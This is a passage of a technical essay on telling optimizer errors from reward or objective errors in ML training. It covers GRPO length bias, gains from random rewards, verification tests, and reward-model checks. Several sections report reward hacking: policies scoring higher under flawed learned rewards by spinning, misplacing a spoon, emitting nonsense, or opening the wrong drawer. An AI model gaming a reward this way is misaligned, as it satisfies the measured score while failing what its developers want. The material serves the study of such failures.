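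PACE accepted only the real improvement in the first experiment and almost nothing in the second. But reaching a stake of 20 takes at least eight wins, even with no losses, so PACE can miss smaller improvements. When Shawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE gained 14 and greedy acceptance gained 18.

Hu and Tang tested whether other strict rules led to better results over whole runs. One was a standard significance test. Another, the prior-based rule, combined the measured gains with what pilot runs had shown about typical rewrites. A third, the split-half rule, accepted the best rewrite on half of the selection set only if it also won on the other half.

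None of these rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 examples, the prior-based rule scored 2.1 points lower on average and the split-half rule 1.6 points lower, but these differences could be due to chance. The significance test accepted only three changes in 16 TREC runs and missed 7.4 points of real gain with the 1.5B model and 12.3 with the 7B model.

The prior-based rule had looked better when Hu and Tang replayed individual decisions with 16 fresh examples each time. Greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the prior-based rule did 0.77 points better.

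Reusing the selection set may explain the difference, because it can make greedy acceptance more conservative. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 selection examples right, or 75%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% would typically get about 11 right, so the loop would reject it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. The current instruction's lucky score is harder for a replacement to beat, unless the replacement benefits from the same luck.

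Two findings are consistent with this account, though neither isolates the cause. With 16 examples, rewrites accepted after an earlier one overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, whereas the model predicts 9.7 for a fresh selection set. In an exploratory test with only three seeds, drawing a new selection set each round doubled the number of accepted changes but lowered the final real gain from 21.3 points to 14.4.

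The split-half rule is also handicapped by choosing among the rewrites with only half of the examples. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found in simulations of randomized experiments that no single correction was best for every purpose. Choosing the highest raw average across all the data lost the least value through wrong choices. A method that estimates the winner's performance with less bias can therefore make a worse choice.

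Held-out examples may be more useful for reporting progress than for deciding which changes to accept. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting and current instructions on examples that the loop never uses for selection. With 64 such examples, this took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection examples uses to score its candidates. Re-scoring removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average real gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so confirming a small gain would require a few hundred examples.

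### When fresh data repeat the error

Held-out data can't correct an estimate if they affect it only through a model with the same flaw. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows this with the earlier example, in which the recommended treatment achieves nothing. The treatment is a dose between 0 and 1, and its benefit rises linearly to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to zero at 1. Researchers assign doses at random, collect unlimited data and fit a straight line that starts at zero.

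The line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, but using it to choose a dose leads to a dose of 1, where it predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the real benefit is zero. Fitting another line to a separate sample gives the same prediction, because the error comes from assuming a straight line, not from chance in the first sample. A more flexible model can fail in a similar way, because the usual methods for preventing overfitting can bias its predictions where data are scarce, and an optimizer may favour those cases.

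Measuring the outcome at a dose of 1 would expose the error, but real data often contain few cases that match a recommendation. The same paper simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 US locations, in which no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. Models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees still predicted gains of around 60%. Retraining them on resampled data didn't reliably remove the false gains.

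An unbiased check uses only refugees whose actual location matches the recommended one, and gives more weight to unlikely matches. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match, so the estimate is very noisy. The simulation doesn't show that real refugee-matching systems are ineffective. After seeing the criticism, researchers behind one such system developed estimates of its benefit that don't rely on predicted outcomes.

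The held-out tests of rewritten instructions avoid this problem because they mark the chosen system's own answers. But they use the same marking rule as the selection set, so a flaw in that rule can raise both scores equally, and comparing them won't reveal it. In the coding example at the start, fresh tests of the same kind would reveal the 10 points lost between the estimate and the thorough test run, but not the 15 points lost between passing the tests and doing what users asked for.

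The TREC results may include a mild case of this. A hand-written guide to all 50 question types raised the 1.5B model's accuracy only from 10.5% to 11.3%, while the loop with 256 examples gained 24 points. The loop's best instructions included worked examples and rules about answer format, so some of the gain may come from writing labels in a form the marking program recognizes. Held-out accuracy doesn't separate this from a better understanding of the questions.

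Adding more judges doesn't help much if they share a bias. *Decision System Engineering* calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, although averaging their scores cuts random noise to 29% of a single judge's. If such a panel overrates a certain kind of answer, it will probably overrate it on the held-out examples too.

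## Two disputed cases: longer answers and random rewards

A held-out score can show that a gain is real, but not which part of training produced it. Researchers usually try to work that out after the run, and two well-known results show how hard it is. In one, answers grow longer during reasoning training. In the other, accuracy rises even though the rewards are random. Some researchers attribute each result to the optimizer, and others have evidence against that explanation.

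### A penalty spread over more tokens

When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, the model's answers grew steadily longer. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth could come from the arithmetic of GRPO.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, then divides by the number of tokens in the response:

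$$\text{weight of each token in response } i = \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, both have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives the short answer a penalty of 0.01 per token and the long one 0.0025, whereas the correct policy gradient would give every token in both answers the same weight. The effect on the gradient is the same as dividing each response's advantage by its length, so training penalizes the short wrong answer as if it were four times as bad as the long one. If both answers were right and had equal advantages, training would reinforce the short one four times as strongly.

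The reward R is the same for a long wrong answer and a short one. Only the surrogate that training optimizes favors the longer answer, so this preference is an optimizer error.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half of the answers are right and 0.24 if one in 16 is right, so the division doubles the advantages in the first case and roughly quadruples them in the second. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. The division doesn't change which answers training reinforces for a given question.

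Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. It still subtracts the group's average reward, and it divides every response by the same constant, such as the maximum length allowed.

Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to rise more slowly, GRPO's answers kept growing, but Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, with no loss of accuracy.

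This is good evidence that the divisions cause the late growth. It doesn't show how much each contributes, because Dr. GRPO removes both at once. The early growth needs another explanation, since it also happened without the divisions.

The length bias is older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source versions of PPO they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length. They suspect programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training text has the same length. As with the k3 penalty, teams could therefore publish a correct formula but run code that didn't match it.

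### The same division, the opposite result

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, accept this arithmetic but argue that the bias matters little in GRPO, because positive and negative advantages roughly balance. Suppose a group contains a right and a wrong answer of 100 tokens, and a right and a wrong answer of 400 tokens. The short answers get weights of +0.01 and −0.01 per token, and the long ones get +0.0025 and −0.0025. Right answers become shorter and wrong ones longer, but nothing pushes the average length up or down.

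They think the division does more harm in GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a variant of GRPO that makes training more stable for mixture-of-experts models. GRPO computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its old one and ignores tokens whose ratio has already moved too far. GSPO takes the geometric mean of these ratios across the response and ignores the whole response if that mean has moved too far.

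In this setup, GSPO ignored an answer if its ratio rose by more than 0.25% or fell by more than 0.2%. Right answers tend to reach the upper limit and wrong answers the tighter lower one, so GSPO ignored more wrong answers than right ones. The remaining updates came mostly from right answers, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also reads images, and changed only the loss. Its answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. They then multiplied each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. This method, LUSPO, led to much longer answers than GSPO:

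| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024 accuracy, GSPO | AIME 2024 accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing the division from GSPO made answers longer, whereas removing it from GRPO had made wrong answers shorter. The division's effect on length therefore depends on which responses clipping leaves in the update and how many of them are right. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that the division matters little in GRPO, but they didn't remove it from GRPO to test this.

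They also reversed the trend without changing the loss. The image-reading model's answers got shorter when they trained it with GSPO on a broad set of science questions, but longer when they added a set of harder mathematics problems. Someone who saw only the second run would have had no reason to suspect a bias toward short answers.

### When longer answers are right more often

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, derive a condition for when GRPO lengthens answers. A response ends when the model writes an end marker, so a response of 500 tokens contains 499 choices to continue and one to stop. If all of its tokens get the same advantage, the group's total push toward continuing is

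$$\Phi = \sum_i A_i\,(|y_i| - 1) - \sum_i A_i = \sum_i A_i\,|y_i| = N\sigma\,(L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{wrong}})$$

N is the number of responses, σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and the two L's are the average lengths of right and wrong answers. The simplification works because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If two right answers average 500 tokens and two wrong ones average 400, Φ is 4 × 0.5 × 100 = 200, and answers get longer. Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO only amplifies whatever link between length and correctness its samples already have.

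Their version of GRPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, though, so it already lacks the division that Liu, Chen and colleagues blame. With that division put back, the same calculation gives

$$\Phi' = -2\sum_i \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

The two formulas can disagree. Suppose two right answers have 300 tokens each, and two wrong ones have 100 and 700. Wrong answers are longer on average, so the first formula gives −200, a push toward shorter answers. The second gives about +0.01, a push toward longer ones, because the 100-token failure takes most of the penalty. Both groups of researchers can therefore be right about the version they studied. (Φ is a rough measure, since it counts every token equally, however unlikely the model was to stop there.)

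A reward that favours length would also make answers grow. For example, *Cliff* uses a stronger model to find the first mistake in a wrong answer, and can give credit for the correct part before it. For a model based on Qwen3-4B, raising this credit from zero to the full amount increased the average length from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens, while average accuracy on mathematics fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. Han and colleagues think the credit gave the model an incentive to prolong the safe opening of an answer. That fault lies in the reward, but a plot of average length would look much the same if the cause were a biased division.

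Average length is therefore weak evidence about the cause. Separate averages for right and wrong answers would be more informative, because dividing by length favours longer wrong answers but shorter right ones. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length that continued after reward gains slowed, but most of the growth in R1-Zero could still have come from longer answers being right more often.

### A reward with no information

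The second case seems easier to settle, because random rewards remove the objective as a possible explanation. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1.

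Under a random reward, every policy receives 0.5 on average, so no change to the policy improves R and the true gradient is zero. A consistent change in behaviour must then come from how the optimizer processes the reward. If so, the change is an optimizer error that happened to help, because it raised accuracy, which the designers wanted.

Shao and colleagues found that training seemed to strengthen the model's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of answers contained code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training on random rewards, 95.6% of answers contained code.

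If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. A more direct test was to make the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This opening raised its accuracy by 15.0 points but lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

Random rewards didn't generally help Llama or OLMo2 models. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. The weak and faulty rewards changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

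### How clipping can favour likely tokens

Shao and colleagues suspected the clipping in GRPO, which limits how far several updates from one batch can move a token's probability. Clipping removes the gradient for a token with a positive advantage if its probability has risen by more than 20%, and for a token with a negative advantage if its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Under random rewards, a token whose probability has moved by more than 20% in either direction therefore receives only the updates that move it back.

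Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show why this favours likely tokens. For a token with an initial probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies, and it pushes the probability up. A policy could thus become more likely to write what it already tends to write, such as Python code, without any information from the reward.

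Three groups tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. Two of these made only one update per batch, so no probability could change before the update. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient or the natural policy gradient more closely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated GRPO training several times with and without clipping.

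| Study | Random rewards with clipping | Random rewards without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Gain of about 21 points | No reliable gain in 650 steps, with large differences between seeds |
| Oertell and colleagues | Large gains or losses, depending on the seed | Flat |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy could decline | Accuracy often improved |

The first two studies suggest that clipping matters, and the third suggests that it doesn't. Shao and Chen even used the same training problems, though with different prompts. Chance may explain part of the conflict. If unclipped runs are equally likely to rise or fall, three will all move the same way a quarter of the time.

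Oertell and colleagues blame shortcuts such as clipping and normalization, which can make an update differ from the true gradient. They also tested GRPO on a bandit with two equally good arms, where it drifted toward whichever arm was more likely at the start. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, did not. Because the bandit has no benchmark to memorize and no reasoning to bring out, it is the cleanest evidence that the bias exists, but it can't show that the bias is large enough to explain 21 points in a language model.

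Even without clipping, updates that average zero can change average accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 85%, and noise is equally likely to raise or lower the logit by 1. The probability becomes 94% or 68%, for an average of 81%.

*Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work in its first version, but by its 2026 conference version it presented clipping bias as the explanation.

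### Memorized problems and a low starting score

Wu and colleagues argue that the gains come mainly from contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the benchmark's problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

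They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, each taking 5 or 10 steps to solve. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding bad answers and penalizing good ones quickly ruined performance.

This result shows that random rewards do not help a strong mathematical model on every mathematical task. It is weaker evidence about memorization, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. According to Wu and colleagues, clipping strengthens tokens that are already very likely, and typical tokens in the 10-step problems had a probability of only about 0.5. Random rewards might therefore fail on these problems because the token probabilities are too low, whether or not the model has memorized anything.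 A better test would use new problems on which the model's token probabilities are as high as on MATH-500.

Contamination also explains only where the right answers came from, not why a random reward would bring them out. Wu and colleagues attribute that step to clipping, as Shao and colleagues do, but they think training strengthened memorized answers, while Shao and colleagues think it strengthened useful habits.

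Part of the gain from random rewards may reflect a low starting score. A chat template is a fixed wrapper of instructions and markers around each question. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's template and 69.0% without one. The model trained on random rewards reached about 71%. Training may thus have done little more than offset the template's effect on the score, as Wu and colleagues also suggest.

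Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a model said to reason better after training should at least beat the score that the untrained model gets with a few worked examples in its prompt. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues raised a similar concern about evaluation and also criticized the algorithms. If the starting score is misleadingly low, there may be much less improvement to explain.

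### Is the clipping bias large enough?

Chen and colleagues make the most direct case against clipping as the explanation. They split the quantity that GRPO maximizes into an unclipped part and a correction for clipping, then calculated bounds on the size of each. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens in their runs and never more than 0.2%. With their settings, the unclipped part was at least 17 times as large as the correction. They conclude that the clipping bias is too weak for the model to learn anything from it.

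The conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. The bound compares the typical sizes of the unclipped part and the correction, but under random rewards the unclipped part is noise that averages zero, while the correction may keep pointing in the same direction. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a constant bias grows in proportion to that number, so at a ratio of 17 to 1 the bias would catch up after about 290 updates. The true ratio could be far higher than 17, so this doesn't show that clipping caused the gains. The training runs are still better evidence than the bound, but they conflict with those by Shao and colleagues.

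Chen and colleagues agree that clipping changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its options. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. In their theory of unclipped training on two options, random rewards lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 82% and raise it if the probability is higher.

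Lower entropy didn't reliably mean better answers, since accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in some where it fell. When the researchers trained the same model on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Greater certainty helps if the model's most probable answer is usually right, but on hard problems that answer is often wrong.

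They also report gains in other models. Without clipping, random rewards raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. With clipping, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. QwQ-32B also made early gains when trained on AIME problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, did not make similar gains.

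These results show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and that contamination alone isn't enough to produce it, but not that the effect can occur without contamination. Chen and colleagues say that the distilled Llama's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500, and QwQ-32B comes from the same developer as the Qwen models.

In place of clipping, they propose that strong models benefit because random rewards mislabel their answers less harmfully. If c of the G answers in a group are right, the advantage that right answers lose, compared with correct rewards, averages

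$$\frac{c\,(G - c)}{G}$$

For a group of 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are. This helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models. But the loss is also 1.75 if only 2 answers are right. In every case, random rewards give right answers an average advantage of zero. The formula doesn't explain why accuracy would rise, because a smaller loss relative to correct training isn't a gain.

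### Causes that overlap

Shao and Oertell changed the algorithm, Wu changed the problems, and Chen changed both the model and the clipping. Nearly every change altered the result, as one would expect if the gain needs several conditions at once: the model must already favour good answers, something must strengthen that preference, and the test must leave room for improvement. *Mirage or Method?* concludes that the deciding factor is whether the pretrained model can already solve the task within a few attempts. Even if that is true, clipping could still be how training exploits this ability.

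*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. No experiment has yet varied these factors in combination. One such experiment would turn clipping on and off for both memorized and new problems, with and without the template, over enough seeds to average out the noise.

Without such an experiment, the available figures aren't enough to divide the 21.4-point gain from random rewards among the proposed causes. Asking for Python raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points, and dropping the template raised it by 18.4. These add up to more than 21.4, so the two changes probably fix some of the same failures, and neither number measures that cause's share of the training gain.

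## Tests that separate optimizer error from objective error

The dispute over random rewards is hard to settle partly because the evidence comes from whole training runs. For many failures, researchers can run a quicker test that needs no training. They take one bad output, find a better one, and check which has the higher score under R.

### Scoring a better output

Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers, calls this the Optimization Verification test. His first example is a speech recognizer that scores possible sentences and uses beam search to look for the highest-scoring one. Someone says "I love machine learning" and the system writes "I love robots". Call the correct sentence y* and the system's sentence y<sub>out</sub>. An engineer computes both scores:

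- If R(y*) > R(y<sub>out</sub>), the scoring function ranks the two correctly and the search missed the better one. The optimizer needs work.
- If R(y*) ≤ R(y<sub>out</sub>), the scoring function fails to prefer the correct sentence. R needs work.

Ng recommends repeating this for every mistake in a development set and counting the results. If 95% of the mistakes come from the scoring function and 5% from the search, improving the search can remove only about 5% of them.

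The test also works for reinforcement learning. In Ng's example, a learned controller lands a helicopter with its engine off, a manoeuvre that human pilots practise for emergencies. The reward combines smoothness, accuracy and other qualities into one number, with a large penalty for crashing. The controller lands more roughly than a pilot, so the engineer uses the reward to score a flight by each. If the pilot's flight scores higher, the learning algorithm failed to maximize the reward. If the controller's flight scores at least as high, the reward weighs those qualities wrongly. The pilot's flight only has to be better than the controller's, not the best possible.

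Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made this comparison on three simulated robot tasks. They trained a reward model on 52,326 pairwise preferences generated from a known true reward. They trained one policy on the reward model (R) and another on the true reward (V), and scored both with the reward model.

| Task | Score under R, policy trained on R | Score under R, policy trained on V | Success, policy trained on R | Success, policy trained on V |
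|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

R scored the worse policy higher every time, which is an objective error. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, the reward model had learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so a spoon behind the person's head scored even better than one at the mouth. These reward models had ranked 93% to 98% of unseen pairs correctly, so high accuracy on held-out preferences did not guarantee a sound R.

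### Why a correct ranking doesn't clear the reward

The main weakness of the test is that it compares only two outputs. If R ranks y* above y<sub>out</sub>, the optimizer missed a higher-scoring output, but the highest-scoring output of all may be worse than either. For example, the system's output might score 5, the better one 7, and a worthless output that nobody has looked at 9. The test attributes the error to the optimizer, but a perfect optimizer would return the worthless output. Something similar happened with the translation models whose exact search returned empty translations.

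A better search could therefore be expected to fix at most Ng's 5%. It might fix less, and it might introduce errors into sentences the system currently gets right.

If R instead scores the worse output higher, R is wrong about that pair, but the optimizer may also have failed to maximize R. In the reaching task, another policy might score far above 45, and the comparison doesn't show whether that policy would do the task well.

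The scores also have to come from R, not S. In the earlier lock-in example, a lucky instruction got 12 of 16 examples right on the selection set and a better one got 11. Anyone running the test on those scores would mistake luck for an error in the objective.

Even with exact scores, a test result that points to the optimizer doesn't always mean the training algorithm has a bug. A network may be too small to fly like the pilot, whatever algorithm trains it. A KL penalty can also keep a policy away from the best answer by design. In the earlier two-token example, the exact optimum under the penalty still produced the unrewarded token 87% of the time. Each of those samples would look like an optimizer error, but the remedy would be to lower β rather than debug the code.

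### Computing the best policy

In a small enough problem, researchers can calculate the best policy under R and avoid the weakness of comparing just two outputs. On the five-by-five grid described at the start, let r be the reward for falling into the pit. After discounting and step costs, the eight-step path to the goal and the four-step path to the pit are worth

$$R_{\text{goal}} = 0.95^7 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) = 6.38$$

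$$R_{\text{pit}} = 0.95^3\, r - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) = 0.857\,r - 0.285$$

The path to the goal serves as y*. With r at 5, R scores the goal path above the pit path, so the ten runs that ended in the pit were exploration failures by the optimizer. With r at 20, the pit path scores 16.86 and the same behaviour is optimal, so the error is in R. The two paths score equally at r = 7.774.

Jueng calculated the best policy with value iteration, which solves for the value of every cell and so could not overlook a better policy. Watching the agent was not enough, because every training episode at r = 5 ended in a pit, and Jueng at first misread that behavior. A faulty implementation is unlikely, since the same learning rule, with the original rewards and 50,000 episodes, chose an optimal action in 98.5% of cells on average.

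The answer can depend on whether the discount is part of R. Without discounting, the goal path is worth 9.3 and the pit path r − 0.3, which raises the threshold to 9.6. With a pit reward of r = 9, the pit is therefore better under the discounted reward, but the goal is better under the undiscounted total. Many teams discount mainly to make training easier, and they would call pit-seeking at r = 9 an optimizer error. A team that prefers early rewards would blame the objective.

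When nobody can calculate the best policy, simpler checks can still reveal an exploration failure. Before changing the algorithm, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward and whether a scripted expert can solve the task. It also recommends checking whether the reward takes more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps to arrive, where γ is the discount factor, and whether safety filters or action limits turn different attempts into the same executed action.

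The grid passes most of these checks. A scripted walk reaches the goal in eight steps, well within the limit of 20. A random policy also gets positive reward, but mostly from the pit. Checking whether exploration ever reaches the best reward would be more useful, but it requires a scripted expert or some other source of good behaviour.

### Changing the optimizer

Another test changes the optimizer but keeps R the same. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) compared PPO and GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to a model's weights, scores about 30 altered copies, and moves the weights toward the better ones. In one task, Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With the same number of training evaluations, a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 0.3% to 0.5% accuracy with PPO and GRPO and 14.4% with evolution strategies. A program can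 check these answers, so a flawed reward is an unlikely explanation for the gap. PPO and GRPO missed much of the attainable reward, which is an optimizer error.

A second experiment shows how a swap can mislead. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with the reward

$$R(y) = -\,\big|\,\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(y_{\text{ref}})\,\big|$$

where y<sub>ref</sub> is the shortest correct answer. GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies did not, although they had no KL penalty at all and earned a similar average reward.

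The reward R is flawed here, though it would be natural to blame GRPO. If the reference answer to "Name one primary color" is "Red", any three characters earn the highest possible reward. A sensible answer and nonsense can therefore tie on the verification test, which Ng counts against R. Evolution strategies happened to settle on a good answer among many that R rated equally. The paper suggests that they favour solutions whose neighbours in weight space also score well, which may be true of sensible answers more often than of nonsense. If so, the optimizer influenced the outcome, but another optimizer could still exploit the flaw in the reward.

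The reported averages also exclude the GRPO models that produced nonsense, so they don't show whether those models earned more reward than evolution strategies did. If they did, evolution strategies may have optimized less. Swapping the optimizer is most informative when it raises R. If R stays the same and only V improves, the most likely explanation is that R doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes.

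Comparing a single run of each optimizer could also show a difference that is due only to chance. Across four runs of each setting, the standard deviation of GRPO's reward was roughly 0.04 to 0.06, compared with less than 0.01 for evolution strategies.

A more controlled version of this test is to keep the method but remove one of its approximations, as VeXact did by making the inference and training engines compute identical probabilities. If R and V both rise, the approximation was causing harm, but if R rises and V falls, the problem is in the objective.

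Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this pattern with nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. They made agents more capable, mainly by using larger networks. In five of the nine cases, greater capability lowered the true reward. In one of these cases, the reward measured average traffic speed instead of commuting time. A small network learned to merge a car onto a highway, while a larger one stopped the car on the ramp, which kept traffic on the main road fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

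In four cases the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain level of capability. A moderate improvement to the optimizer can therefore raise V even when a slightly larger one would sharply lower it, so a good result doesn't show that R is sound. Some flaws in R are also harmless. In an Atari game, rewarding an agent for surviving without shooting also raised its score, because the agent passed more checkpoints.

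These experiments change more than the optimizer, since a larger network also makes new policies possible. When Pan and colleagues gave agents finer control over acceleration, the specified reward stayed about constant while the true reward fell. As with the short answers, policies with the same R can differ greatly in V.

### Changing the data or the reward

Re-scoring a selected system on fresh examples can reveal selection luck, but not a flaw in the marking rule that both scores share.

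Some tests examine the reward itself. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that judging a learned reward by the policy it produces can't distinguish a bad reward from failed training. Their EPIC method instead measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. It ignores differences that never change which policy is best, and a small distance limits how much an optimal policy for one reward can lose under the other.

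However, EPIC needs the true reward for comparison. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that people learn a reward because they can't write the true one down, so EPIC is most useful on benchmarks where researchers already know the true reward. The paper instead examines which parts of the input affect the reward model's score. This can expose a strange rule before training, but some of the changes it detects would not prevent a policy from succeeding.

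McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, recommend freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. They found that some rewards worked for the policy trained alongside them but failed to train a new one. Such a failure can reveal a flaw in the reward that the first policy never encountered. But the new policy may also fail because the reward, though sound, is hard to learn from. Razin and colleagues showed this difficulty with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores barely differed between outputs.

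The verification test can help separate optimizer error from objective error by scoring the old, successful policy and the new, failed one with the same frozen reward. If the successful policy scores higher, the new training run missed a higher-scoring policy. If the failed policy scores at least as high, the reward is wrong.

### Checking a reward before training

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the optimizer and replaced the reward with one known to be correct. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. R came from Robometer, a model that estimates success from camera images, and V came from the drawers' actual positions in the simulator. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

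| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The Robometer and completion-signal runs used the same starting policy and optimizer, so the extra wrong-drawer failures with Robometer came from the reward. On a physical robot, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The rate was 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

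A team watching only the success rate would have seen it rise. Robometer looked accurate as well. Given one successful attempt and one failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, however, that figure was only 54%. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of failures, so the average hid the problem:

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

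For the same reason, applying the verification test to random pairs of successes and failures would have indicated optimizer error about 85% of the time. Separate results for each type of failure would have been more informative.

Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs only the initial policy. A team runs the policy, labels each attempt by outcome, scores every attempt with R, and compares the average score of each type of failure with the average for the attempts it could replace. For training with a KL penalty, the reasoning is exact when optimization is weak. If p<sub>c</sub> is the share of attempts with outcome c, then as β falls from a very high value,

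$$\frac{d \log p_c}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[R \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[R]$$

Training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. On the drawer task, average rewards were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies that the other failures averaged about 0.18. Training therefore replaced the low-scoring attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though R scored successes slightly higher.

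A second task was to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the target. In one arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. The check predicted that training would favour the decoy, and decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the check predicted no rise, and decoy stacks disappeared.

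The check was right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. Each check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. Two of the studies tested a repair. After each attempt, the simulator put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, and Robometer scored the new images. This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training with the repair no longer produced more of these failures than training on the completion signal did.

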